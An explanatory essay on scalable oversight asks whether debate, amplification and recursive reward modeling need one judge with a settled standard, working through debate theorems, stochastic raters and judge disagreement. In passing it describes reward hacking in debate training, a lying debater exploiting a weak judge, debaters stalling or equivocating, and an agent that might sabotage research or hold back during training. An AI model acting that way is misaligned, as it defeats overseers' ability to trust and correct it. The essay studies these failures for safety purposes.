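# Do debate and other scalable oversight schemes need one judge with a settled standard?

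## What does the judge do in debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling?

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks they can't check unaided. Three proposals from 2018 still shape the field: debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling. Each breaks a hard question into smaller pieces, or has AI systems argue until only one small piece is in dispute, and then relies on a judge for the final verdict. The judge is usually a person, but could be a group with a voting rule or a model trained to imitate people. Every judge has a standard, stated or not, for deciding whether an answer is correct or better than another.

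The judge's verdict matters because developers train the system on it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the basic arrangement. A person gives feedback on what the system did, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict that feedback, and developers train the system to get high scores from the reward model. This assumes that the person can tell good work from bad by looking at it.

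### Work that people cannot check by looking

People can often judge an AI's work directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts with tasks a person can demonstrate, such as labelling an image, then moves on to tasks a person can't perform but can recognize when they go well, such as a robot doing a backflip. On harder tasks, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice even with an explanation. Leike and colleagues suggest that this can happen because the material is very technical (raw machine code) or very large (a corporate network), or because the consequences arrive late, as when somebody releases a new gene into an ecosystem. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls such tasks "beyond human scale". One of its examples is economic policy, where a person could perhaps judge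 the advice after several years of growth figures, but that is far too slow for training.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on open problems in mathematics in a single day. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete proof that a computer can check. For those, the computer checks whether the steps follow, and a person only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had posed. The rest need expert readers. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which is a fairly normal rate for frontier mathematics but shows that the reading matters. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) goes much further and calls the release industrial pollution. Its narrower point, that human attention is finite and there are now more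 manuscripts than people can read, can be accepted without sharing that view.

Mathematics is relatively easy to judge, since experts who read a proof carefully tend to agree about it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call tasks like checking a proof "crisp". They call tasks without clear criteria, on which reasonable experts may disagree, "fuzzy". Working out what a research paper implies is a fuzzy task. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether there is a bus in a picture. Others leave a contested question, meaning one on which informed, reasonable people still give different verdicts.

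### The three schemes

In debate, two AI agents see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the question, the answers and the whole exchange, and names a winner. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge something like "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose flaws in the other's case. The scheme assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the judge only has to recognize a flaw once an opponent has pointed it out. A theorem about an idealized version of the game, with a computer program as judge, supports the hope that a weak judge could settle very hard questions this way. The agents train by playing against copies of themselves, with the verdict as the reward. Human time is expensive, so Irving and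 colleagues expect a model trained on human verdicts to judge most of the debates. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a Gemini model on mathematics problems. One player, Alice, wrote a solution and another, Bob, criticized it. A weaker model then judged whether Alice's answer was correct, voting eight times. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Without Bob, training drifted toward wrong solutions that the judge accepted, a failure known as reward hacking. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and peak accuracy was about two percentage points higher. Bob won almost every round by writing more until the researchers capped the length of his critiques. The eight votes come from one model answering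 the same question repeatedly, so a split of six to two reflects that model's inconsistency and doesn't show how different people would have voted.

In debate, the judge has to check the debaters' claims. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on programming and logic puzzles with known answers. Debate helped in three pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to accept the objections as testimony and summarize them. Five pairings is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense, because a judge who only reports what the critic said adds no check. People seem able to do the job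 at least some of the time. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% afterwards. They also note that earlier debate experiments used a single judge for each debate.

In amplification, a person takes a question too big to answer alone and asks smaller questions that would help, one at a time. A copy of the model answers each one, and no opponent challenges the answers. As judge, the person decides how to split the question and how to combine the subanswers. The judge sees a short list of subquestions and subanswers, possibly without seeing the full material. The model then trains to produce in one step the answer that the person and the copies reached together, and the improved model helps with harder questions.

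Christiano and colleagues work through an example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. Subquestions cover how useful each design is, what it costs and what could go wrong. Each of these splits further, into matters like typical delays or the price of comparable projects, until it reaches leaf questions small enough to answer directly. But somebody still has to decide which risks are acceptable and how to trade costs now against costs later. Christiano and colleagues have no outside measure of a good answer. What counts as good is implicit in how the person combines the subanswers, which usually takes "both facts and value judgments". Their experiments do not test that step, because the tasks were things like finding the shortest path through a network, and a hand-written algorithm stood in for the person.

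In recursive reward modeling, a person still evaluates finished work, but with help from AI agents. The user first trains an agent on a task simple enough to evaluate alone. That agent then helps the user evaluate a more capable agent, and so on. Leike and colleagues imagine an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so assistants summarize the plot, check the spelling, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. The user reads these reports alongside all or part of the book and judges its quality. A reward model learns from these judgments and is used to train the writing agent. As the chain grows, the user does a smaller share of the evaluating, but the whole chain is still supposed to serve their idea of a good novel.

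### One traveller's vacation

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question "Where should I go on vacation?", which needs no expertise. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge, who is also the traveller, thinks of the warmth and leans toward Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, so the judge now favours Alaska. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, and the judge favours Bali again. If Alice has nothing more to say that could change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bob wins.

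The exchange stops when one debater sees no way to change the verdict again, not when the traveller feels sure. The traveller may have felt sure after hearing "Bali", having forgotten about the passport, and again after hearing about the passport, not knowing of the faster service. The debaters follow one line of argument to its end rather than listing everything that might affect the choice, such as the beaches in Bali or the Alaskan summer. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was already a good enough answer to Alaska.

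This debate should produce the best destination if the traveller can rank any two. If Alice opens with anything less than the best one, Bob can name a better one and win, so Alice is safe only if she opens with the best. The debaters may know a thousand places the traveller has never heard of, but the traveller only has to compare two at a time.

That argument depends heavily on one person's ranking of the two places. Anyone could check the facts about the passport and the two weeks, but they are decisive because this traveller would choose Bali if free to go to either place. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) retells the example and includes a branch in which a debater objects that Bali is far too hot, and Bob answers, "You prefer too hot to too cold." This is a good argument, and it is a claim about the judge. If the judge preferred being cold, it would be false, and Bob would need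 a different reply.

Even whether a debater can justify refusing to answer depends on the judge. Irving and colleagues let a debater argue that a question has no confident answer, for example because Bali and Alaska are too different to compare as vacations. To defeat that argument, the opponent has to find an advantage of Bali that, in the view of the traveller judging the debate, no advantage of Alaska offsets or leaves in doubt. The result therefore depends on the traveller's taste. In the board game Go, which they also use as an illustration, the rules determine who won, so any novice could judge a game between two champions by checking the rules and counting the score, and all would reach the same result.

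If a couple travelling together judged the same debate, and one loved heat while the other loved snow, it would no longer be obvious what would count as a correct verdict.

### Four ways two judges can differ

People reach different verdicts for different reasons. If two friends add up a restaurant bill and get different totals, one of them has made a mistake, and checking the receipt again will show who. Two colleagues might disagree about whether to drive to the airport or take the train because one of them hasn't heard that the motorway is closed. When she learns that it is, she changes her mind.

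People can also disagree because they read a question differently. For example, two people who have seen the same flat and the same map are asked whether the flat is close to the station. One says yes, because it is ten minutes away by bicycle, and the other says no, because it is forty minutes away on foot. Each is right about the question they had in mind, and no further fact about the flat shows which question they should have answered, so someone has to say what "close" was supposed to mean. Finally, people can disagree because they weigh the same facts differently. A brother and sister are choosing between two care homes for their father, one with better nursing and the other near enough for daily visits. They have toured both and agree about everything they saw, but they prefer different homes.

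Only the disputes caused by a mistake or a missing fact have an answer that both people would accept if they learned more. The cyclist and the walker can end their dispute by agreeing on a definition, but they would be choosing which question to ask rather than discovering an answer. The brother and sister may come to agree after a long talk, but nothing guarantees that they will.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists reasons why people give wrong answers, and most of them fall on the easier side of this divide: biases, gaps in expert knowledge, and questions that take more computation than a person can do in their head. The paper's ideal is reflective equilibrium, which it defines as the answer a person would give if they had their biases pointed out, all the knowledge in the world and unlimited time to think. It predicts that even then, individuals and cultures would still disagree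 with one another about which actions are good.

In practice the four reasons are hard to tell apart. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a judge who must decide how relevant an experiment is to whether a new AI system is covertly pursuing a goal of its own. If two experts disagree, one may have missed a flaw in the experiment or not read a related paper. They may also mean different things by "relevant", or differ in how far they are willing to extrapolate. A training process that collects only verdicts receives the same data in each case, one yes and one no.

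The 2018 proposals mostly leave this aside deliberately. Leike and colleagues call the question of whose preferences an agent should follow obviously important, but restrict themselves to "aligning a single agent to a single user". *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* likewise deals mainly with one person's values, on the ground that one person is hard enough. That was a reasonable place to start, but Bowkis and colleagues observe that current schemes still assume a single human who can give a clear and correct judgement on each small piece, while experts will disagree on some pieces.

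A scheme absorbs a difference between judges if it reaches the same answer whichever of them judges. Debate can do this to some extent when judges differ because some lack facts, as the passport example shows. Which other differences can it absorb, and can amplification or recursive reward modeling do better?

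## Do the theorems about debate assume one person or one rule?

In the best-known theorem about debate, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a function H. It takes the text of the question and everything the debaters have said, and returns 1 for true or 0 for false. H must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the text. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

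Working alone, H can answer only questions that a quick program can answer. If a debater may hand H a suggested solution, H can also deal with puzzles like sudoku, where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. An opponent extends the range further. Alice makes a move x, Bob makes a reply y, and H reads both along with the question q. Alice can force a win if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that there is a move such that, for every reply, H returns 1. A chess player who announces mate in two is making the same sort of claim with one more turn: there is a move such that, for every reply, there is another move that gives mate.

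Each turn adds another "there is" or "for every". Under Theorem 1, if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, every problem in the class PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which perfect play gives the right answer. PSPACE contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in Go when the number of turns is limited. If the debater had no opponent, such judges could handle only the sudoku-like problems, which most computer scientists believe form a smaller class.

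The proof is two sentences long because it uses a textbook result that any PSPACE problem has an equivalent chain of "there is" and "for every" that ends in a quick test. The proof uses that test as H. A long computation shows why such chains exist. Suppose Alice has to say what state a computer will be in after a million steps and what state it will be in halfway. If her final state is wrong, at least one half contains a mistake, and Bob says which. They split that half again, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about a single step, which H can check.

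### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues use the same trick to count the primes below a very large number, and it also works for a small one. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice says there are seven. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two counts must add up to seven, so at least one of them is false. Bob picks a half with a false count, and Alice has to split that half the same way.

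| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Her count, lower half | Her count, upper half | True counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 4 and 2 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 and 1 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 0 |

Alice eventually has to say that 15 is prime. H tests 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. If Alice had said six and split that count truthfully, Bob would have had no false half to pick. With numbers of up to 100 binary digits, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> candidates but only 100 rounds, and H still only has to add pairs of counts and test one number. Bob's job is much harder because he has to know which half is false.

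### The same answer every time

Whether 1 is a prime is a convention. Mathematicians now say that it isn't, but some used to say that it was, and a judge who agreed with them would count seven primes below 16. Alice's answer would then be right, and she could defend it whatever Bob argued. Theorem 1 covers both judges, so perfect play gives six with a judge who uses the modern convention and seven with one who uses the older convention.

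The theorem doesn't cover a judge who counts 1 as a prime on some days but not on others. The statement "There is a move such that, for every reply, H returns 1" is true or false only if H has a settled answer to each text. With this judge, Alice could answer seven, defend it perfectly, and win or lose depending on the day.

So H has to be one function, but it can be made up of several people. Three mathematicians who vote on the last number would do, provided that the same three always vote, each always votes the same way on the same number, and the majority decides. The couple who disagree about heat and snow would also do if they adopted a rule such as "one of us decides about winter trips and the other about summer trips". A committee counts as one function even if its majorities on related questions contradict one another, because H may be any quick function. A committee with new members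 for each debate doesn't count, and covering it requires a theorem with a stochastic oracle in place of H. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) defines such an oracle as one that answers each query independently, even when it has answered the same query before.

### Who chooses the judge

For each problem, Theorem 1 allows a judge chosen to suit it. The judge for counting primes would be no use for Go. The theorem implies nothing about a judge fixed in advance, such as a particular doctor or a group of volunteers, and gives no reason to think that any human is suitable. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only", note that the judges in them are "limited but free of error", and leave it to experiments to determine whether people are good enough.

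Nobody can choose a suitable H until the problem has a right answer, and this order matters even more for a contested question. The number of primes below 16 has a right answer once somebody decides whether 1 counts as a prime. For the choice between the two care homes, somebody would have to decide how much nursing is worth a daily visit before there was a right answer. With the brother or the sister as H, debate could find the best home by that person's standard, but the theorem gives no way to choose between the two siblings.

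### One person, consistent verdicts, true verdicts

The claim that debate needs one judge could mean that a single person must give the verdicts, that the verdicts must be consistent, or that they must be true. The proof of Theorem 1 relies on the verdicts being consistent, but it doesn't require a single person to give them. The verdicts are true because whoever applies the theorem picks an H that fits the problem.

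*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* concentrates on one person, though "not because the group case is unimportant", and no theorem depends on that choice. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges as one remedy if individuals turn out to judge badly.

The safety argument adds the requirement that verdicts be true. Developers who use debate on a hard question can't pick a program that already contains the right standard. They have to use people, or models that imitate people, and these judges can be perfectly consistent and still wrong.

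A small experiment by Irving and colleagues shows how this can happen. Two debaters argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, and the judge, a neural network the researchers had trained beforehand and left unchanged, saw only six pixels. With random pixels it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. The successful lies clustered on two digits. The liar could easily persuade the network that a 5 was an 8, or that a 4 was a 9. The researchers think this was probably because debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so the honest one couldn't point to a blank space where an 8 would have had a line. The network's consistency didn't prevent these mistakes, and if anything it helped the liar, who could rely on the same weakness each time.

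*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests, only as an intuition, that debate may correct the mistakes of judges above some threshold of ability and amplify the mistakes of judges below it. That seems plausible for judges who differ in skill, but it is less helpful for the brother and sister, because neither is a better judge than the other.

### When the truth wins

To find out whether debate leads to the truth, one needs a measure of truth that is separate from the judge. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, use a function τ that gives the distance between an answer and the truth. In their model, a debate promotes truth if perfect play leads only to answers at distance zero. The judge is part of the rules of the game rather than a player.

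In their simplest version, feature debate, the world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question is the value of some function f of those features. The debaters, who know every feature, each give an answer and then take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. Lying doesn't help them, because the judge could check. The judge starts with correct probabilities for what the world might be like, updates them perfectly, and estimates the value of f. The debater whose answer is closer to that estimate wins.

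If the answer depends on no more than N features, the judge reaches the right answer, because an honest debater can reveal all of them without help. With one more relevant feature, debate can fail completely. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all eleven of its bolts are perfect, which they are, and each debater can show the judge ten things. The honest debater shows ten perfect bolts, and the other debater shows only irrelevant details about the paint. If the judge thinks perfect bolts are extremely rare, the judge will assume the eleventh is probably flawed and conclude that the bridge is unsafe.

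Kovařík and Carey describe other ways debate can fail. If the answer depends on whether an odd or an even number of features are present, the judge may learn nothing until the last feature is revealed. When the debate is too short for that, both debaters do best to answer "one half", which is wrong. A debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem, which the opponent must then spend a turn solving. They suggest that if it makes a big difference who speaks last, the debate is probably far from promoting the truth.

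These results assume an ideal judge, and Kovařík and Carey leave biased judges to future work. The model still helps show which disagreements debate can resolve. Two judges who start with different beliefs about the world will reach the same answer if a debater can reveal every feature that matters and neither judge had ruled out the truth from the start. In a shorter debate, their starting beliefs may still decide the verdict.

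The situation is different if the judges disagree about f. The brother's f gives most weight to nursing, and the sister's gives most weight to visits. Even a debate that showed them every feature of both homes could leave them with different verdicts. τ would not settle the disagreement either. Kovařík and Carey suggest that, for choosing a restaurant, τ could measure how dissatisfied one would be at each, but that depends on who is eating. They also list which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial as a question for debate. Somebody would have to define social benefit before the model could be useful there.

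### A newer theorem with the same kind of judge

Theorists have since dropped the assumption of unlimited debaters, but many still work with a fixed judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) treats human judgment as an oracle that gives one settled yes or no to each leaf question. The oracle is also a black box, so the debaters can ask it questions but can't see how it works. Li and colleagues observe that all earlier theory on debate uses a black box too.

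Their protocol suits arguments that don't depend on any single piece of evidence. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says 66 out of 99 papers do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 are wrong or don't support it, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking one of these at random, without knowing which they are. If Alice says 50 out of 99, a single mistake would overturn her conclusion, and Bob wins by pointing this out. Otherwise the debate moves on to the paper Bob picked and continues in the same way down to a leaf question.

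With three levels like this, a false claim loses at least one debate in 64 on average, so about 300 debates are enough to catch it with 99% probability. Checking everything would mean answering nearly a million leaf questions.

These figures depend heavily on the judge being settled. With a settled judge, an honest Alice never loses, so one loss in 300 debates proves that her claim was false. But if the judge answered one leaf question in a hundred wrongly, an honest Alice would lose at least one of the 300 about 95% of the time. Whoever ran the debates would have to tolerate some losses and hold many more debates. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for mistakes in a related setting, where a person checks a language model's claims. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. But it still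 assumes that there is a correct way to carry out each check.

The protocol of Li and colleagues also requires everyone to agree at the start on a rule for turning answers about the papers into an answer about the claim. One possible rule is to follow the majority of papers. A reader who trusts only large studies would use another, and could reject Alice's conclusion while agreeing with the verdict on every paper.

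### Good human input

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, try to draw a conclusion about a real system from theorems like these. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. They argue that debate training could make the agent honest most of the time, provided that the agent doesn't hold back during training, that debaters can't win with arguments whose flaws neither side can find, and that the human judges, or models imitating them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they face.

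To defend this last premise, a developer would have to show that human verdicts contain only limited systematic error "with respect to reality", and that the model imitating the judges adds only a limited amount of its own. Random errors should cancel out over training. In mathematics, the developer could compare verdicts with known answers, though good results there might not carry over to other subjects. Without known answers, the developer could check only that the verdicts look reasonable and avoid known biases. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

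They also warn that a debater might use the same term in different senses within an argument, and that judges who see only the leaf questions might miss it. In the example of the flat near the station, one judge, thinking of a bicycle, agrees that the flat is close to the station. Another, thinking of walking, agrees that anybody who lives close to the station can walk there in ten minutes. Both verdicts are reasonable, but together they imply that the walk takes ten minutes when it takes forty. Some forms of debate guard against this by letting debaters cross-examine each other, but the one Buhl and colleagues use as their example does not.

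The safety case doesn't need a single person either. The human judgment in it "could be an average or sample of multiple human judges", and Buhl and colleagues hope that finding the right number and type of judges will improve it. They exclude questions that involve value judgments, which makes the premise much easier to defend, but those questions are hard to separate from the rest. One of their sample tasks is to work out which rule is "appropriate" for caching (keeping material ready for reuse) in software. An engineer who cares most about speed may well choose a different rule from one who cares most about cost.

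If 60 out of 100 engineers prefer the faster rule and 40 prefer the cheaper one because they disagree about what the software should do well, nobody has made a random error that averaging could remove. Nobody can measure their systematic error either until someone settles that disagreement by deciding what the software should do well.

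## Can the judge be a population whose members disagree?

If 60 engineers out of 100 prefer one caching rule and 40 prefer the other, a debater who doesn't know which engineer will judge can't know which rule the judge will prefer, but can still know how the engineers split. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, built a form of debate around predicting how likely the judge is to give each answer. The judge is a stochastic oracle, which answers yes to each question with a probability fixed for that question, like a rater drawn at random from a population.

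The debate is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater and the judge both need only limited effort. In Theorem 1, the debaters had unlimited computing power. Here the honest debater needs only somewhat more computing power than it takes to work through the problem once, even against an opponent with unlimited power, and the judge checks a single step. But the honest debater must be able to write out the whole solution in steps that people could check, however many there are.

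*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an essay about the same work, explains the appeal of debate with the case of Robert Moses, who held no elected office but drafted laws for New York State. A few phrases in those laws gave him enormous power, and the legislators who voted for the laws didn't notice. To be sure that an AI hadn't done the same, expert lawyers would have to read every line of every law it drafted in training. In a debate, a rival as skilled as Moses would point to the phrase, and the lawyers would only have to read that phrase.

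With a settled judge, Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob points to one he thinks is wrong, and a person checks it. But if people split 60 to 40 on that step, Bob can't call either answer wrong, so Alice also has to write down a probability.

### Forecasting the raters

Alice and Bob debate a procedure, a series of instructions, some of which require human judgment. Alice claims that if randomly drawn raters supplied the judgments, the procedure would return "yes" at least two-thirds of the time. Bob disputes this, and they go through the procedure one step at a time.

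1. Alice states the probability that the step comes out yes, given the earlier answers it depends on.
2. Each debater picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole number, so 0.62 and 0.85 make 0.47.
3. If the result is no higher than Alice's probability, the step counts as a yes, and otherwise as a no. The debate carries on from that answer.
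4. If Bob thinks Alice's probability is off, he can stop the debate. The judge then puts the question at that step to many raters. If the share who say yes is close enough to Alice's probability, she wins, and otherwise Bob does.
5. If Bob never stops the debate, the answer at the last step is the verdict.

The random numbers replace drawing a rater. If either debater picks its number at random, the sum is random, so the other debater can't steer the debate toward convenient answers.

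Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher plans to find the existing studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and do the statistics. Deciding whether a flaw is clear takes judgment. Suppose Alice leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of raters would see a clear flaw in it. Bob stops the debate, and the judge asks the raters. Alice wins if close to three quarters of them see the flaw.

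If 95% of the raters see the flaw, Alice loses even though nearly all of them agree with her about the study, because her job was to predict their answers and she got them wrong. The quarter who see no flaw don't count against her if she has allowed for them in her prediction.

Both debaters base their predictions on what they have learned about people, so only the judge's questions take up human time. After training, the system runs the debate without raters, and users trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

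### What the theorem guarantees

Alice's forecasts need to be more accurate when small errors could have a larger effect on the final result. Suppose a procedure has 100 steps, all of which must pass, and 98.9% of raters would pass each one. The whole procedure passes 33% of the time. If Alice forecasts 99.2% at every step, the predicted pass rate is 45%, although each forecast is off by only 0.3 percentage points.

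The Lipschitz constant K measures this sensitivity. Let M be the procedure, O the population of raters and O′ any other population. Then K is a number large enough that

|P(M comes out yes with O) − P(M comes out yes with O′)| ≤ K × D,

where D is the largest difference between the two populations' yes rates on any single question. If K is 1 and the populations never differ by more than one percentage point, the final probability can't move by more than one point. If K is 20, it could move by twenty.

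Theorem 6.2 applies to procedures that return yes either more than two thirds of the time, in which case the claim counts as true, or less than one third of the time, in which case it counts as false. Under the theorem, the judge accepts a true claim at least 3/5 of the time if Alice plays honestly, whatever Bob does (completeness), and accepts a false claim at most 2/5 of the time if Bob plays honestly, whatever Alice does (soundness). These margins are thin, but taking the majority verdict of about 130 debates would raise the reliability to 99%. In each debate, the judge needs on the order of K² answers from raters, however many steps the procedure has.

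The proof treats Alice's slightly wrong forecasts as correct forecasts about a slightly different population. Let d be 150K, rounded up. If every forecast is within 1/d of the truth, the definition of K implies that the final probability is off by at most K/d, which is no more than 1/150. Even allowing for unlucky samples of raters, a true claim wins about 63% of the time, slightly more than the 3/5 in the theorem.

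*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* is a computer-checked version of this proof. It defines K separately for each claim and population, so K can be small for a claim on which raters largely agree, even if the same procedure is very sensitive on other claims.

### Twenty million answers

If a procedure asks one rater one question and reports the answer, K is 1 and d is 150. Alice's forecast then has to be within 1/(4d), or 1/600, of the share the judge finds, so her forecast of three quarters would pass only if between 74.8% and 75.2% of the raters saw the flaw. To measure the share that precisely, the judge collects 192 × d² × ln 100 answers, which is 192 × 150² × 4.605, or about 20 million.

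The other two rows of this table apply the same formula to procedures made up as illustrations.

| Procedure | K | Tolerance | Answers for one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater answers one question | 1 | 1/600 | 20 million |
| Majority of 101 raters from an evenly split population | about 8 | about 1/4,800 | 1.3 billion |
| 100 steps that must all pass, at a 99% rate each | at least 63 | about 1/38,000 | 80 billion |

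With the majority vote of 101, a one-point shift in the population changes the chance of a yes by about eight percentage points. The 100-step procedure passes 37% of the time when the rate at each step is 99%. If that rate fell to 98%, the procedure would pass only 13% of the time, so K must be at least 23. If it rose to 100%, the procedure would always pass, so K must be at least 63. With K at 63, the check would take nearly ten answers from every person alive.

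The numbers in the proof are larger than they need to be. An ordinary polling calculation with the same tolerance gives about two million instead of 20 million, and a looser tolerance would reduce the number much further. A thousand raters can measure a share to within about three percentage points. That may well be enough when K is 1, because the final probability can then be off by only a few points. When K is 63, an error of that size at every step could change the result completely.

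Debate is also supposed to take less human effort than asking people about every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that it does so only if K is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps. With the constants in their proof, even a procedure with a K of 1 would need more than 20 million steps before debate took less effort than a single run with human answers throughout. A literature review that calls for a few thousand judgments is far shorter than that.

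### Splits that do no harm

Disagreement over one caffeine study is harmless if Alice predicts it and the conclusion would be the same with or without the study. One run of the debate may include the study and another may leave it out, but both reach the same answer. This improves on Theorem 1, which doesn't cover a judge who answers differently on different days.

Suppose instead that caffeine appears to help only if that one large study counts, and raters are evenly divided on whether it has a clear flaw. The procedure then comes out yes half the time, which is between one third and two thirds, so the theorem doesn't apply. The inequalities in its proof still hold, and with a probability of one half they imply that an honest Alice can keep the judge's acceptance rate from falling below about 47%, and an honest Bob can keep it from rising above about 55%. Neither debater can gain much by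 lying, but the verdict is close to a coin toss. A developer would have to run the debate many times to see the split, because a single run gives only a yes or no.

Whether a question has a clear answer, in the theorem's sense, depends on the procedure as well as the people. If 60% of a population would say yes, asking one of them gives a yes 60% of the time, which is too close to even to count as a clear answer. Asking 101 of them and following the majority gives a yes about 98% of the time, which does count. The 100-step procedure has the opposite effect. It counts as passing only if at least about 99.6% of raters would pass each step, and as failing if 98.9% or fewer would. Very few groups of experts agree that often, so a long chain of contested judgments is a poor candidate for this kind of debate even when each judgment has overwhelming support.

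Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, suggest making a task's result less sensitive to individual human answers by asking several people and taking the majority answer, or by rephrasing the question. They show that a single AI can prove its result to a judge without an opponent if changing a small fraction of the human answers wouldn't change that result. In one of their protocols, the AI first fixes its full list of questions and answers with a cryptographic fingerprint, so that it can't alter the list later, and the judge checks a few entries at random. If the result can withstand errors in 1% of the answers, the judge needs on the order of a hundred checks.

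Taking a majority vote helps when most judges agree and a few make mistakes. If the population is evenly split, the majority among 101 randomly drawn judges changes from one draw to the next, so the result is no steadier than a single judge's. At 60 to 40 the majority is steady, but the 40% have no effect on the answer. That is an improvement if they were careless, but if they care more about cost than speed, the developer has chosen the majority's priorities over theirs.

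### A new rater for every question

The theorem assumes that each answer is independent, as if a new rater answered each question without knowing about the earlier ones. Real people are more consistent from one question to the next, and this can change the result.

Suppose 90% of reviewers are lenient and would pass all twelve studies in a review, while the other 10% are strict and would pass none. The review stands only if all twelve studies pass. One randomly chosen reviewer judging every study would accept the review 90% of the time. But if a new reviewer is chosen at random for each study, all twelve pass only 28% of the time (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). This is below the theorem's one-third threshold, so the review counts as failing.

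Independent answers can also support a conclusion that nobody holds. In the example of the flat near the station, suppose half the raters judge closeness by cycling and half by walking. No rater would accept both that the flat is close and that anyone who lives close can walk there in ten minutes. But if two independent raters each judge one of these claims, both will say yes a quarter of the time.

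A developer could avoid this by having one person answer every question in a debate. The answers would then be consistent with each other, but the theorem would no longer apply, because the answer to the tenth question would depend on whether the rater was strict or lenient. To check Alice's forecast fairly, the judge would have to find many people who had given the same first nine answers.

### Choosing the people and the plan

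Someone also has to choose the population, even if the judge is drawn from it at random. Three quarters of statisticians might see a clear flaw in a study where only a quarter of psychology students would. Alice can learn to forecast either group, and the theorem holds for either, but the review would include different studies and might reach a different conclusion. As with the two conventions about whether 1 is a prime, debate can work out what follows from a standard once someone has picked it.

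In a second version of the caffeine example, the researcher asks whether caffeine helps without supplying a plan. Alice has to propose a plan, justify it step by step and carry it out, while raters judge whether each part is clearly correct. A claim now counts as true if some plan for it would pass more than two thirds of the time.

This gives Alice a lot of freedom when reasonable people would accept more than one plan. Suppose most raters would accept either a plan based on final exams after six weeks or one based on memory tests after one week. If caffeine helps by the first measure and not by the second, then "caffeine helps" and "caffeine doesn't help" both count as true. Alice could defend whichever she started with, and an honest Bob would usually lose. The theorem allows this because it treats each claim separately and lets both a claim and its opposite have acceptable plans.

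### When the raters are wrong

Here, the raters' answers define what is correct. If most people make the same mistake about a study, an honest Alice has to predict the mistake and build her argument on it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the case where the oracle is wrong on some questions as an open problem.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, offers a partial answer. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which. One debater, Bob, may mark up to that fraction of all possible questions. Whenever the humans are asked a marked question during the debate, he may replace their answer with any other. If his opponent, Alice, still wins, her argument doesn't depend on any small set of answers being right. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, she can win exactly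 when such an argument exists.

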